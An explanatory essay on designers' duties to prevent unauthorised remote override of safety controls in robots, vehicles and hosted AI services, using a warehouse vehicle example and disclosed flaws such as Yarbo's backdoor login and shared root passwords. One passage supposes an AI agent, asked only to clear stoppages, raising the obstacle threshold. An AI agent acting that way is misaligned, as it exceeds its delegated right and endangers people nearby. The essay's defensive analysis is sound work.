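# Designer duties to prevent unauthorised override of safety controls in remotely accessible AI systems

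## How remote administration reaches a system's safety controls

Remote administration means changing a system's settings, software or permissions over a network. Companies manage warehouse robots, robot lawnmowers, cars and AI services this way. Many of these systems can injure people, so their designers build in safety functions. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) on machinery defines a safety function roughly as one that reduces a risk and whose failure would raise that risk. One example is a robot stopping when somebody steps in front of it.

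If the network connection reaches the safety function, someone can remotely make the robot stop later than it should, or not at all. Any act with that effect is an override, whether it is a command, a changed setting or replacement software. Some overrides are proper, such as when a technician needs to move a stalled robot whose scanner no longer works. An override is unauthorised when the person or program making it has no valid right to make that change, at that time, on that system. The designer, meaning whoever decides how the system and its remote access work, determines how far into the system the connection reaches before any intruder or careless technician can use it.

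### An invented warehouse vehicle

This section uses one invented example, a driverless vehicle that carries pallets through a warehouse where people also walk. Its figures are round to keep the arithmetic simple.

The vehicle's speed limit is 1.5 metres per second, a brisk walking pace. A laser scanner sweeps the floor ahead, and the vehicle stops when the scanner detects a person within 3 metres. The vehicle takes 0.5 seconds to react, during which it travels 0.75 metres. It then brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared, which takes one second and another 0.75 metres. In total it travels 1.5 metres after the scanner detects the person, which leaves 1.5 metres to spare.

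That margin is smaller than it looks. A person walking towards the vehicle at 1 metre per second covers 1.5 metres while it is stopping, and so reaches it just as it comes to rest.

All of these figures are settings that can be changed from a web console. Even the reaction time depends partly on a setting, the number of consecutive sweeps in which the scanner must detect the same obstacle before the brakes come on. Requiring several sweeps keeps the vehicle from stopping for drifting dust.

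The Danish manufacturer Mobile Industrial Robots (MiR, 2024) advertises a driverless pallet truck, the MiR1200 Pallet Jack, that moves up to 1,200 kilograms at 1.5 metres per second. MiR sells it with AI software that finds the pallets and a program, MiR Fleet, that manages many vehicles together.

### The parts, from scanner to support desk

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes the control loop at the core of such machines in its 2023 *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security*. Operational technology is programmable equipment that acts on the physical world. In a control loop, sensors send readings to a controller, which compares them with a target value, called the set point, and sends commands to actuators, the motors, valves and brakes that do the physical work.

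The warehouse vehicle's sensors are a laser scanner, cameras and wheel counters. AI software between the cameras and the controller recognises pallets, estimates the vehicle's position, picks a route and outputs a request, such as a destination and a speed. Because the software has learned from examples, nobody can list beforehand everything it will request. In joint guidance with partner agencies on AI in operational technology, CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US and Australian cyber security agencies, are wary of letting such software make the final decision. They note that predictive models already run close to the machinery, some on local controllers, while large language models mostly stay in the business systems above. They advise that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings.

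The ordinary controller turns the request into motor commands many times a second and keeps the vehicle within its speed limit. The safety function only checks the scanner's readings against one rule, that the vehicle must stop if a person is within 3 metres. When the rule applies, the safety function brings the vehicle to its safe state, the condition a system should enter when something goes wrong. The safe state depends on the system. A pallet truck should stand still, but an aircraft in flight needs a different safe state.

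In many plants, the safety function runs on separate equipment. According to NIST, the purpose is to keep the safety system working if the ordinary control system fails. Engineers used to keep the two systems physically apart and unconnected. Some newer products let them communicate or combine them in one device. This lets the safety system report its status to the ordinary controls, but it also gives a remote user a path from those controls to the safety system.

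MiR's security advisory *PSA-003* (2021) warned that its robots came with standard accounts and default passwords for the web interface. If the customer hadn't changed the passwords, an attacker who knew them and was on the same wireless network could take control of the robot. The emergency stop would still work, because it runs on a separate safety controller made by another firm, SICK. However, *PSA-007* (2021) reported that the safety controllers in robots shipped before June 2020 also had default passwords, which an attacker who had reached the robot's internal network could use to effectively disable the emergency stop. From June 2020, MiR gave each robot's safety controller its own password and supplied it on a printed sheet.

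A safety controller also relies on configuration data that somebody has written. MiR's *Safety configuration file*, a page of the pallet truck's manual, gives checksums for the safety controller and its three scanners. A checksum is a short number that a program computes from a file, and any modification to the configuration changes it. An inspector can therefore see that the settings have changed from the original, but the checksum does not prevent the change.

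Three parts of the system are further out, where the people on the warehouse floor never see them. The first is the vehicle's cloud console, a web page where a user sets the speed limit or the detection distance, which is then sent to the vehicle. The console belongs to what NIST calls the "platform tier", the layer of a connected industrial system that passes commands from business software down to the machines and manages the machines themselves. This layer can run on site or in a cloud provider's data centre. The second part is the update service, which sends new software to the vehicle. A console user can alter the 3-metre figure, but an update can replace the program that reads it. The third is the maker's support connection, through which a technician opens a session on the vehicle's own computer to find out why it is misbehaving. Such a session often carries full administrative rights,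 in which case the technician can change both the values and the program, and may be able to erase the record of having done so.

The safety function of an AI model that a company hosts on its own servers may be a filter on the model's output or a limit on the tools it can use. As with a remotely administered vehicle, someone can change that function from a console.

### Why makers keep the connection

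A designer could avoid the problem by not connecting the system to a network, and for a long time makers of industrial equipment mostly left their products unconnected. But there are good reasons to connect. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, published in January 2026 by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre with partner agencies, lists several benefits: live data analysis, maintenance before a part fails, and remote monitoring and administration.

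Repair is the oldest of these reasons for remote access. NIST estimates that operational equipment lasts 10 to 15 years, sometimes longer, compared with three to five for ordinary office computers, and for some of that equipment only one vendor offers support. A warehouse in a remote town may wait days for the vendor's engineer to arrive, though the engineer might be able to find the fault over the network in ten minutes.

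Updates matter for safety because researchers find flaws after delivery, and the maker has to correct them in machines already in use. *Mobile Industrial Robots Vehicles and MiR Fleet Software*, an advisory on the same robots from the US agency CISA, lists installing the latest software as its first remedy. Repairs to a safety function often arrive through the same channel that can weaken it. Testing limits how quickly updates can be installed, since NIST also warns that the vendor and user both need to test an update to operational equipment thoroughly, and that the system may need fresh validation afterwards.

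Fleet software lets an operator change a route or lower a speed limit on forty vehicles without visiting each one. A mistaken or malicious change reaches all forty just as quickly as a correct one. AI adds another reason to keep devices permanently connected. CISA and ASD's ACSC note that some devices now come with AI features that may need the internet to work at all, and they suggest that buyers ask whether the vendor can do without the connection.

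### Faults and adversaries

Safety and security are separate professions that start from different ideas of what goes wrong. Guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC always uses "safety" to mean physical safety, the prevention of harm to people or property by equipment. It uses "security" to mean protecting information and information systems, in particular their confidentiality, integrity and availability.

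Safety engineers deal mainly with unintended faults, such as a worn brake, a broken wire, a programmer's slip or a tired operator. They can estimate how often many of these happen. If two scanners each fail unnoticed on one day in 10,000, for unrelated reasons, both will be blind on the same day about once in 100 million days. Much of safety design relies on this multiplication, and on making machines stop when they lose a signal, so that a cut cable halts the machine.

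Redundant scanners and an automatic stop on loss of signal don't help much against somebody who wants the vehicle to misbehave. An intruder with the one password that administers both scanners can switch both off at the same time, so the chance of losing both is no longer the product of their separate failure probabilities. The automatic stop isn't triggered either, because the intruder's command arrives as a normal message from a valid account. NIST notes that designers of the large control systems used by utilities usually build in plenty of redundancy, but that it may still not be enough against a malicious attack.

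Security specialists tend to overlook that their usual remedies of locking a system, logging people out or shutting it down can hurt someone when a machine is moving. Nobody should have to type a password to press an emergency stop. NIST calls any security measure that impairs safety unacceptable.

How sharply to separate safety from security is disputed. Leveson (2020), a system safety engineer, argues for one definition that covers both, and for analysing them together with methods from system theory. She also holds that neither is the same as reliability, and that security should involve more than protecting information and keeping intruders out. In the warehouse example, her view seems right about the harm, since a person hit by the vehicle is no better off if the wrong speed limit came from a typing error than if it came from an attack. Menon and Vidalis give another reason to join the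 two, which is that a successful breach may undo the separation between safety-critical software and the rest, or disable the backup that the safety case relies on. The distinction is still useful when assessing evidence, however, because a brake's failure rate is good evidence about faults but almost none about what a person with a stolen password will do.

### Who does what, and who may

Four parties handle the vehicle between its design and its use in the warehouse. One is the designer, who in law is often the manufacturer. The EU's machinery regulation also counts as a manufacturer a firm that has others design or build a machine and then sells it under its own brand.

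An integrator fits the machine into a particular site, which can be a substantial job. MiR's *Product presentation* describes its pallet truck as partly completed machinery, which means that an integrator must build it into a complete robot system and commission it before use. Integrators also inherit security decisions. CISA's advisory mentions two insecure defaults on the MiR robots: they could start from a USB drive, and the computer's start-up settings had no password. MiR left it to integrators to change these defaults and told them in writing to consider doing so. Whether a written instruction is enough to meet a designer's duty is a hard question.

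The operator is the organisation that runs the vehicle from then on, here the warehouse company. Most official guidance is written for operators, although the NCSC also encourages integrators and manufacturers to supply products that are secure by design, with documents that let customers judge the risks of the connection. The maker's support staff, who may work for the maker or a contractor, tend to have the deepest access to the vehicle while being least able to see the floor it drives on.

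Because so many people are entitled to connect, the console has to authenticate each party that does, which establishes who is asking, and authorise each request, which decides whether that party may do what it asks. In NIST's example of an office door, a reader takes the data from an employee's badge and a door controller verifies it, which is authentication. The door opens only if the access server approves, which is authorisation. Such a system can limit who enters, at what time and for how long, so an employee with a genuine badge may still be refused entry to a laboratory at midnight.

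Consoles often check who is logging in but do too little to limit what each user can change. If everyone who logs in to the vehicle's console can change every setting, then the clerk who checks battery levels can also shorten the 3-metre stopping rule, and so can anyone who obtains the clerk's password. If support staff share one password, the console cannot identify which of them has logged in.

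The person with the most at stake, someone walking down an aisle in front of the vehicle, has no account. That person relies on safety settings that strangers can change, and cannot find out whether they have. Home users are in much the same position. In May 2026 the robot mower maker Yarbo confirmed a researcher's findings about shared passwords and remote diagnostic access in its products. TechRadar reported that he had already hijacked a 200-pound mower remotely. The warehouse vehicle's console is ready, and its maker would like to turn it on. What must the designer ensure first?

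## Which settings are safety-relevant

The designer first has to find out which settings can weaken the safety function, because their names don't reliably show this. In 2025 Volvo recalled 11,469 hybrid and electric cars because some could lose their brakes after coasting downhill for 1 minute and 40 seconds in certain driving modes. According to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, the defect came from an over-the-air update that Volvo had issued to fix the rearview camera.

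### A test by effect

A setting is safety-relevant if changing it can defeat a safety function, whatever its label on the screen. Software versions and permissions count as settings too. The designer can test each setting by asking whether any value the system accepts, alone or together with accepted values of other settings, could make the safety function fail to act, act late or act less.

A setting is safety-relevant if the system accepts two configurations that differ only in that setting, and the safety function works in one but fails in the other. The speed limit meets this condition. Being part of a dangerous combination is not enough, because every setting would then qualify, even the console's background colour when somebody also switches off the scanner.

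Whether a setting is safety-relevant depends on the range of values the software accepts. If the manual recommends 1.5 metres per second but the console accepts 3, the designer has to consider 3. Manufacturers selling in the European Union need a test like this anyway, because the EU's machinery regulation requires them to identify safety-critical software and data.

### Speed and detection distance

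The warehouse vehicle's stopping distance is

d = vt + v²/(2a)

where v is its speed, t its reaction time (0.5 seconds) and a its braking rate (1.5 metres per second squared). At the usual 1.5 metres per second, d is 1.5 metres, well inside the 3-metre detection distance. At 3 metres per second, d is 1.5 + 3 = 4.5 metres. Doubling the speed has tripled the distance, because the second term, the braking distance, grows with the square of the speed, and the vehicle now stops 1.5 metres too late. Setting d to 3 metres and solving for v gives about 2.3 metres per second as the highest speed that still fits.

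A careful engineer would not allow even 2.3 metres per second. The vehicle needs 2.91 metres to stop at that speed, and a SICK scanner manual, reproduced on ManualsHive, adds a general supplement of 100 millimetres, which brings the total to 3.01 metres. The manual adds further supplements for such things as measurement errors from reflections. In DGUV's *Using laser scanners* (2015), the German accident insurers' research institute reported that users often ignored the makers' supplements or had a poor understanding of how the scanners work.

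Suppose one manager raises the speed limit to 2 metres per second, and another shortens the detection distance to 2 metres because vehicles keep stopping for people in the next aisle.

| Speed limit | Detection distance | Stopping distance | Result for a person standing still |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s | 3 m | 1.50 m | stops with 1.50 m to spare |
| 2 m/s | 3 m | 2.33 m | stops with 0.67 m to spare |
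| 1.5 m/s | 2 m | 1.50 m | stops with 0.50 m to spare |
| 2 m/s | 2 m | 2.33 m | hits the person |

Either change is harmless on its own. A console that checks each box separately will accept both, because 2 metres per second is a reasonable speed and 2 metres is a reasonable distance. The console has to check the combination and refuse any change that would make d longer than the detection distance. The order of changes also matters. If an operator moves the vehicle from the second row of the table to the third, and the new distance arrives before the new speed, the vehicle runs with the settings in the fourth row until the new speed arrives.

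Reaction time interacts with the other two settings in the same way. Requiring more scanner sweeps before braking might raise reaction time from 0.5 to 1 second. The vehicle would then need 2.25 metres to stop from 1.5 metres per second, which is within 3 metres, but 3.33 metres to stop from 2 metres per second.

Whether a setting is adequate depends on what the safety function is supposed to achieve. The table assumes that the person stands still. If the person walks towards the vehicle at 1 metre per second, only the setting in the first row is adequate, and only just. With the setting in the third row, the vehicle is still moving at about 1 metre per second when it hits the person. The designer therefore has to write down the goal before testing any setting against it.

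Real vehicles often adjust the detection distance automatically. According to MiR's manual page *Field switching and Personnel detection*, its robot switches between predefined protective fields, which are larger at higher speeds and when the robot carries a load. This removes the mismatch in the table, but it makes the stopping function depend on the robot's speed measurement, which comes from encoders on the motors. Encoders count turns, so software needs the wheel size to calculate speed. Wheel diameter can therefore affect safety, though few people would list it among the safety settings. If the warehouse vehicle worked this way and somebody entered a diameter 20% too small, a vehicle travelling at 2 metres per second would register 1.6 and might select too short a field.

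### Thresholds, maps, alarms, logs and clocks

In May 2024 a driverless Waymo taxi hit a wooden utility pole in a Phoenix alley while pulling over at low speed, injuring nobody. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), Waymo listed four conditions that all had to be present for such a collision. The map had no hard road edge between the pole and the driveable surface, the perception software gave the pole a low "damage score", the pole stood in the car's intended path, and there was nothing else nearby that the car would avoid. A better map entry or a higher score would have prevented the crash, so both meet the test for a safety-relevant setting. Waymo changed both the software and the map in 672 vehicles.

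The same reasoning applies to detection thresholds in general. MiR's robots stop for obstacles wider than about 70 millimetres. If a user could raise the warehouse vehicle's threshold to 200 millimetres to stop it braking for loose packaging, the vehicle could miss a person's leg.

A map or geofence is safety-relevant where the vehicle's behaviour towards people depends on it. After a Waymo car drove into a flooded road in San Antonio, the company added weather-related constraints to its maps, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026). If the warehouse vehicle uses a shorter detection distance in zones marked as closed to pedestrians, extending such a zone has the same effect as entering a smaller distance. Moving the symbol for a charging station probably has no such effect, so the map is too broad to classify as a single setting.

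An alarm's volume is safety-relevant if somebody relies on hearing it. The US medical device regulator, the FDA (2025), warned that people with diabetes had missed alerts from their glucose monitors and insulin pumps because of how their phones were set up. Focus mode could block an alert, and newly connected headphones could change its volume. The maker of the medical app doesn't control these phone settings, but the app's safety function depends on them. The FDA told patients to check their alert settings at least once a month and is working with manufacturers on continuous testing. The beeper on the warehouse vehicle is less clearly safety-relevant, because the scanner stops the vehicle whether or not anyone hears the beeper.

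The length of time a system can run without a restart can be safety-relevant, because clock errors can build up. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, traced 28 deaths in the 1991 Gulf War to such an error. The Patriot's computer counted tenths of a second since its last start and converted the count into a number with only 24 bits of precision. The error grew with running time, to 0.0034 seconds after an hour and 0.34 seconds after 100 hours. The radar used the time to predict where an incoming missile would appear next, so an error of 0.34 seconds moved its search window 687 metres, and the battery did not engage the Scud that hit an army barracks. About 20 hours of running was enough to lose a target. The software set no limit on running time, so the clock could become dangerously inaccurate without anyone entering a wrong time. Four days before the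 attack, the army had warned users about "very long run times" without giving a number.

An inaccurate clock could also lead to an injury in the warehouse. Suppose the safety controller uses time stamps to discard scanner readings that are too old. If the scanner's clock drifts ahead, the controller accepts old readings as current, which in effect lengthens its reaction time. At 1.5 metres per second, one extra second uses up the whole margin.

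In the Patriot case, US commanders chose not to attach external data recorders because they believed the recorders could cause an unexpected shutdown. Israeli commanders used them, and the data first revealed the shifting search window. Switching off a log does not stop a vehicle from braking, so most log settings fail the test. They pass if writing the log can slow or halt the safety function, as the US commanders feared. A missing log also makes it harder to discover that a safety function has been getting worse, so logs should still be protected, though less urgently.

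System updates can also disable sensors and alarms as a side effect, according to Safe Work Australia's *Example opportunities and risks of AI and digital technologies* (2026). This is most dangerous when nobody notices. Cardiovascular Business' *Dexcom issues new recall for CGM apps due to safety risk* describes a design error in glucose-monitoring apps that caused users to miss the alert for a failed sensor. If the warehouse vehicle's controller treats missing scanner data as an obstacle, the vehicle stops until somebody investigates, but if it treats missing data as a clear floor, the vehicle keeps driving without detecting obstacles. This rule is among the most safety-relevant settings on the machine, and it may exist only as a line of code.

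### Replacing the model

Waymo's cars have long had a feature that keeps them from impeding priority vehicles such as school buses. The feature was harmless until August 2025, when the company released software with a new method for predicting what other road users will do. Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that the new predictions sometimes led the software to judge that a Waymo car stopped for a school bus was in the bus's way, and the car then drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions, and recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles.

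Waymo's remedy changed the software's priorities so that the car no longer puts clearing the way ahead of waiting for the school bus. Such priorities seldom appear on any console, but they meet the test for safety relevance. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo described cars entering freeway construction zones because the software wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the zone, or both. The school bus problem may also persist. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, regulators opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the 2025 update had failed, because most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the fix.

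Engineers validate each limit together with the model that runs under it, so replacing the model affects all the limits at once. Suppose the warehouse maker adds a camera model that detects people, and the vehicle brakes when the model's confidence exceeds 0.6. In tests, the old model missed one person in 10,000 at that threshold. A new model might be better on average but give lower scores to people who are crouching, so that it misses one crouching person in 50 even though the console still shows a threshold of 0.6. If the new model is also slower and raises the reaction time from 0.5 to 0.9 seconds, the stopping distance at 2 metres per second grows from 2.33 to 3.13 metres.

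Changing the model also weakens the evidence for limits that don't involve it. For example, an old route-planning model might keep a vehicle well away from people, so that the scanner has to stop it once a day, while the new model takes shorter routes past the packing tables and the scanner has to act 100 times a day. If the scanner fails on one occasion in 10,000, the expected time between failures drops from 27 years to 100 days, although nobody has altered the scanner. SICK's *The perfect size of the protective field on an industrial autonomous vehicle* describes warning fields that slow a vehicle early so that people rarely enter the field that stops it. Shrinking a warning field to save time would also make the scanner stop the vehicle more often.

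The old limits may all still be right for a replacement model, but the maker cannot know that without retesting them with it. The same applies when a provider replaces a hosted language model and the prompt or filter stays unchanged.

### Settings that the system changes itself

Some systems keep learning after delivery. If the warehouse vehicle adjusts its detection distance to reduce needless stops, the distance changes without anyone logging in, so a check on who may change settings does not apply. The designer can still apply the test to the full range of values that learning can reach. Learning which aisle is quickest at noon is usually harmless, unlike learning how close to let people come. Similarly, the EU's machinery regulation bars both the machine and its operators from modifying settings or rules, even during a learning phase, where that could lead to a hazardous situation.

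A check that compares each new value only with the last one can also miss unsafe changes that the system learns gradually. Suppose the vehicle runs at 2 metres per second and shortens its detection distance by 10 centimetres a week, starting from 3 metres. After seven weeks the distance is 2.3 metres, less than the 2.33 metres the vehicle needs to stop. The check must therefore compare each new value with the validated one.

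### If everything is safety-relevant

By this test, a wheel diameter, a clock and a line on a map all qualify. An engineer might fairly object that a list containing everything is useless, because if correcting a clock takes two approvals, staff will soon approve changes without checking them. The designer also cannot freeze every setting, because floors differ and a wet one lengthens braking. *Design safety systemically*, part of the Australian government's standard for AI, recommends allowing calibration at deployment where the initial set-up values are critical to safety.

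Engineers usually rank settings by how severe the harm could be and how directly the setting acts. *MIL-STD-882E* (Smith, 2012), the US military's system safety standard, does this for software. Engineers start from a hazard and place the software in one of five categories. The top category is software that controls dangerous hardware when nothing can safely intervene in time. Below it are software that leaves time for an independent safety mechanism to act, software with redundant protections around it, software that only informs decisions, and software with no effect on safety. The category and the severity of the harm together determine how thoroughly engineers must analyse and test the software.

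The standard grades software functions, but the same approach works for settings. The detection distance should rank highest, because a wrong value can kill someone and nothing else on the vehicle compensates for it. A glucose alert that a patient must act on at once also ranks high, while most log settings rank low.

People tend to rank settings one at a time, so they can miss dangerous combinations. A phone's language looks irrelevant to health on its own, but a 2025 FDA recall record describes an insulin pump app that malfunctioned when the phone was set to a right-to-left language such as Hebrew, in ways that could lead to wrong treatment decisions. Designers should therefore rank each setting by the worst outcome it can make possible in any combination the system accepts. This gives the warehouse vehicle's speed limit the same rank as its detection distance. The ranks also go out of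 date. Smith advised re-evaluating the categories when older software becomes part of a larger system, and a new model is an equally good reason to do so.

The designer can also shorten the list by limiting the values the system accepts. Suppose the vehicle rejects any speed setting above 1.7 metres per second and any detection distance below 2 metres, and its reaction time and braking rate are fixed. Even with the worst combination of settings, it stops within 1.81 metres, so neither setting can make it hit a person standing still. The two limits, which rarely need to change, then replace the two settings on the list.

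## When an override is unauthorised

When the warehouse vehicle's scanner fails, a technician may have to clear the aisle by making the vehicle ignore the scanner. The vehicle would respond the same way if a stranger sent the command. The two cases differ in whether the person has a right to give it.

### What the right consists of

A right to override has a holder, a scope, a time and a purpose. An override is unauthorised if any of these is wrong. The warehouse company might allow one named technician to mute the scanner on vehicle 14, at no more than 0.3 metres per second, between 10:00 and 10:30, to drive it to the workshop. A colleague who borrows the technician's login is not the holder. A technician who also mutes the scanner on vehicle 15 exceeds the scope, and one who mutes the scanner on vehicle 14 again at noon is outside the permitted time. If the technician spends the half hour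 showing visitors how close the vehicle can get to them, the purpose is wrong, even though the holder, scope and time are right.

The console can check the account, the command and the time, but not the purpose, because a technician who has to enter a reason can type anything. Purpose is still worth keeping in the definition because a manager who reads the record afterwards can compare the stated reason with what the vehicle did. It also helps the manager decide how narrow the permission should be. For example, if the purpose is to drive one vehicle to the workshop, which takes half an hour, the permission can be limited to that vehicle and that length of time.

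The right to override a control must also come from someone who holds that right. A warehouse manager who may not switch off a scanner during a shift cannot authorise a technician to do so.

A person can be technically able to override a control without having the right to do so. When a console accepts a command, that shows only that no rule blocked it, and the rules may be badly written or absent. An authorised override can also be unsafe. The two managers in the earlier example, who raised the speed limit and shortened the detection distance, may both have had the right to do so, but the vehicle would still have hit somebody.

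### Five ways to lack the right

An override is most clearly unauthorised when it comes from an outsider with no credential, meaning no password, key or certificate that proves who they are. TechRadar's *Insanely dangerous flaw in electric trailer braking system found* reports that security researcher Patrick Forck's in-car remote connected by itself to somebody else's trailer. He and a colleague then found that anyone within Bluetooth range could apply the brakes on an Elecbrakes trailer controller, at almost any force, without pairing or logging in. Applying the brakes triggers a safety function rather than weakening it, so this is not strictly an override, but the control was unauthorised because Forck had no right to operate that trailer. Elecbrakes has corrected the software on two current controllers and told owners of an older one to watch for a fix.

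Other outsiders have a working credential because they stole it or because too many machines share it. *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (Modern Robotics & A.I., 2026) reports that a researcher known as tokay0 took the digital certificate out of a Shark robot vacuum he had bought and used it to control a second one, also his own. The certificate's permissions extended to other Shark vacuums in the same cloud region. SharkNinja, the maker, fixed this in July 2026. The cloud service for Unitree's G1 humanoid robot would give a robot's secret key to any logged-in customer without checking who owned the robot. Both companies authenticated users but failed to limit what those users could do.

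An insider with a valid login can still make an unauthorised override by exceeding their role. One example is the clerk whose job is to check batteries but who shortens the vehicle's stopping distance. Another is whoever changed the instructions of xAI's chatbot Grok in May 2025, against company policy. Insiders are harder to spot than strangers because most of what they do is legitimate. They may also think they are helping, for instance if the clerk makes the change because the vehicles keep stopping needlessly beside the charging station.

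The maker can also act without the owner's knowledge. This involves no break-in, and the maker's staff may only want to repair something, but the route they use is open to others. Unitree's Go1 robot dog had an undisclosed remote connection. Axios reported in *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) that anyone who found the public web interface could see where the dogs were and watch live video from those online, without logging in. If a dog still had its default password, an attacker could use it to take full control.

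Software can override a safety function without a command from any person. The vehicle that shortens its own detection distance by 10 centimetres a week does this. An AI agent with console access to clear stoppages would also do this if it raised the obstacle threshold to clear them. Software can act only within a right that a person or organisation holds and has delegated to it. MiR's robots switch between protective fields by themselves, which is authorised because the maker defined the fields. The agent's change is unauthorised if the company asked it only to clear stoppages. In practice the answer is often less clear, because a company may tell an agent to "keep the vehicles moving" without specifying what it may change.

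### The Yarbo mowers

The Yarbo yard robot case involves three of these: the outsider with no credential, the outsider with a shared one, and the maker acting without the owner's knowledge. Yarbo sells a tracked robot that drives various attachments, including a bladed mower. Andreas Makris, a security researcher in Germany, studied Yarbo's phone app in March 2026 and the robot's files in April. On 12 April he contacted the company and Austin Hackers Anonymous (AHA!), a group that publishes security advisories.

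AHA!'s vulnerability report *CVE-2026-7413* describes robots that ran an undocumented login service, reachable over the internet through a relay. Anyone who logged in had root access, meaning full administrative rights over the robot's computer. Owners could not switch the service off in the settings. The robot restored it during normal start-up, and it survived factory resets and ordinary updates.

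A visitor still needed a username and password. But the administrative credentials were identical on every device running that software, and owners could not change or remove them, according to *CVE-2026-7414* (2026) from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. *A hacker ran me over with a robot lawn mower* (Hollister, 2026), published in The Verge, reported that even an owner who managed to set a new root password would lose it at the next update.

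AHA! estimated the severity of the hidden service at 7.2 out of 10, assuming that an attacker would need a high-level login. The shared credentials scored 9.8. Such scores rate each flaw separately, which has the same problem as ranking settings one at a time. AHA! concluded that the two flaws together gave an attacker "effectively unfettered access" to the robot across the internet. Somebody on the owner's home network needed even less. NIST's *CVE-2026-7415* (2026) records that any device on the same network could send the robot control messages without authentication or authorisation.

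Makris was tracking more than 11,000 machines worldwide, and showed Hollister a map of about 5,400 in the United States and Europe. WFMD, a US radio station, put the number currently affected at roughly 6,000. The figures may count different things, since some machines Makris located may no longer be online or have the flaw. Hollister checked the map by driving to one of the addresses, where he saw the robot. The owner confirmed that the Wi-Fi passwords Makris had obtained were his.

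Makris also told Hollister that a remote command can clear the stop after someone presses the mower's red emergency stop button. TechSpot and Malwarebytes' *Yarbo responds to robot flaws that could mow down their owners* (2026) gave similar accounts. This is the most serious claim in the case for the safety of people nearby, and it has the least public evidence. Hollister doesn't describe a test of the button, AHA!'s advisory on the hidden service doesn't cover it, and Yarbo later accepted the "core technical findings" without mentioning this claim. The claim is still plausible if ordinary software on the robot handles the stop. On the MiR robots, a separate safety controller handled the stop instead.

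The demonstration was in California, at the house of Matt Petach, a retired network architect who owned a Yarbo and had agreed to the test. Hollister lay down in front of the robot while Makris drove it from Germany, nearly 6,000 miles away. The blades were not spinning, and Makris ran the robot in reverse so that its treads would reach Hollister first. It climbed onto his chest without stopping and pinned him until Makris moved it off. This is good evidence that a remote driver could run a 200-pound machine into a person. It is weaker evidence about the danger from the blades, or about how the robot responds to people when it mows forwards by itself.

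By the definition above, Makris had a right to drive that robot because Petach had given him permission to use that machine on that day for that purpose. Earlier, he had used the same access to take control of a robot mowing a field in upstate New York while Hollister watched over video, and Hollister mentions no permission from that robot's owner.

Yarbo first defended the connection. SlashGear's *Attack Of The Killer Lawnmowers* quotes the company telling Makris that it was there by design, to "provide timely and accurate solutions to mechanical or software concerns". Yarbo also assured him that his robot was "under your exclusive control". The company had said that only authorised employees could use the remote access, but The Verge (2026) pointed out that the demonstration had disproved this. Researchers normally give a company time to repair a flaw before they publish. Makris published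 on 7 May, 25 days after his first message, without waiting for a fix. He had found no security contact at the company and doubted that it would act unless somebody shamed it publicly.

The next day Yarbo's co-founder, Kenneth Kohlmann, wrote that the core findings were accurate and that the company's first response had not reflected how serious they were. Yarbo had temporarily disabled the remote connections and reset the root passwords. It still planned to keep remote access, but only for authorised staff and only after the owner agreed. For each visit, Yarbo would log the visitor, the reason, the work order and the time, which comes close to recording the four parts of a right to override. The Verge asked why the company did not remove the connection or make it optional. A few days later Kohlmann promised that Yarbo would remove the connection and let customers decide whether to install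 the feature, as Hollister reported in *Yarbo says it will remove the intentional backdoor* (2026).

In a follow-up, Yarbo (2026) announced that it had retired the old fleet-wide passwords and revoked the shared credentials for remote support. In a second update, Yarbo reported that each robot now had its own certificate and that users could send commands only to devices they owned or had permission to use. The company did not mention the promised choice about installation in either update.

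### Whether Yarbo's own access was authorised

Suppose that nobody outside Yarbo had ever used the hidden login. Did Yarbo's engineers have a right to use it?

There is a reasonable case that owners authorised the engineers' access. People who buy a connected robot expect the maker to look after it, and the engineers had a specific purpose. Information Age's *Hacker hijacks robotic lawnmowers across the world* describes the access as a way for them to log in for diagnostics and upgrades. Makers also routinely send updates that can replace all the software on a machine, and most owners accept them. Those owners have arguably already trusted the maker with as much power as a support login gives.

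However, the robot belongs to the buyer after the sale, so permission to enter it has to come from the buyer, who cannot permit access that nobody has disclosed. A right of access should specify its purpose, holder, scope and end date, and Yarbo's access had only a purpose. It covered the entire computer, had no end date, and was open to anyone who knew the password. Kohlmann conceded that the support functions had not given users enough visibility or control.

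The comparison with updates is the best argument for Yarbo, but owners are less likely to know about a root session. They generally know that their machine receives updates, and an update leaves a version number behind, whereas a root session happens on one machine and may leave no trace. Implied consent can cover what a buyer would expect, but few buyers expect a login that they cannot see, switch off or delete. The access therefore seems to have been unauthorised. Having access is not the same as overriding a safety function, and there is no public evidence that Yarbo's staff ever weakened one. But any override they made through this access would have been unauthorised, whatever their intentions.

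Requiring a maker to ask the owner before every remote change could delay security fixes. Yarbo reset the passwords and sent out corrections automatically, and owners only had to connect the robot to the internet. If Yarbo had needed each owner's reply first, many robots would probably have kept the old password for months. The owner's agreement matters most for changes that can weaken a safety function.

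### A robot that needed no login

Ghost Robotics' Vision 60 is a four-legged robot that armed forces and security teams use. In July 2026, INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026) disclosed three serious flaws in version 5.5.0 of the robot's control app. Anyone connected to the robot's internal Wi-Fi could open its administration page without logging in, then watch the cameras, steer the robot, manage its sensors, and send stop and emergency stop commands. With a modified app, an attacker could also join the real operator's session without the operator noticing.

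The remaining flaw is the most relevant to overrides. Because the robot and its controller did not protect their messages cryptographically, an attacker on the local network could disconnect the operator, take over, and keep the operator from regaining control. An operator's ability to stop a robot from a distance is a safety function, so an attacker who blocks the stop command has overridden it without changing any settings on the robot.

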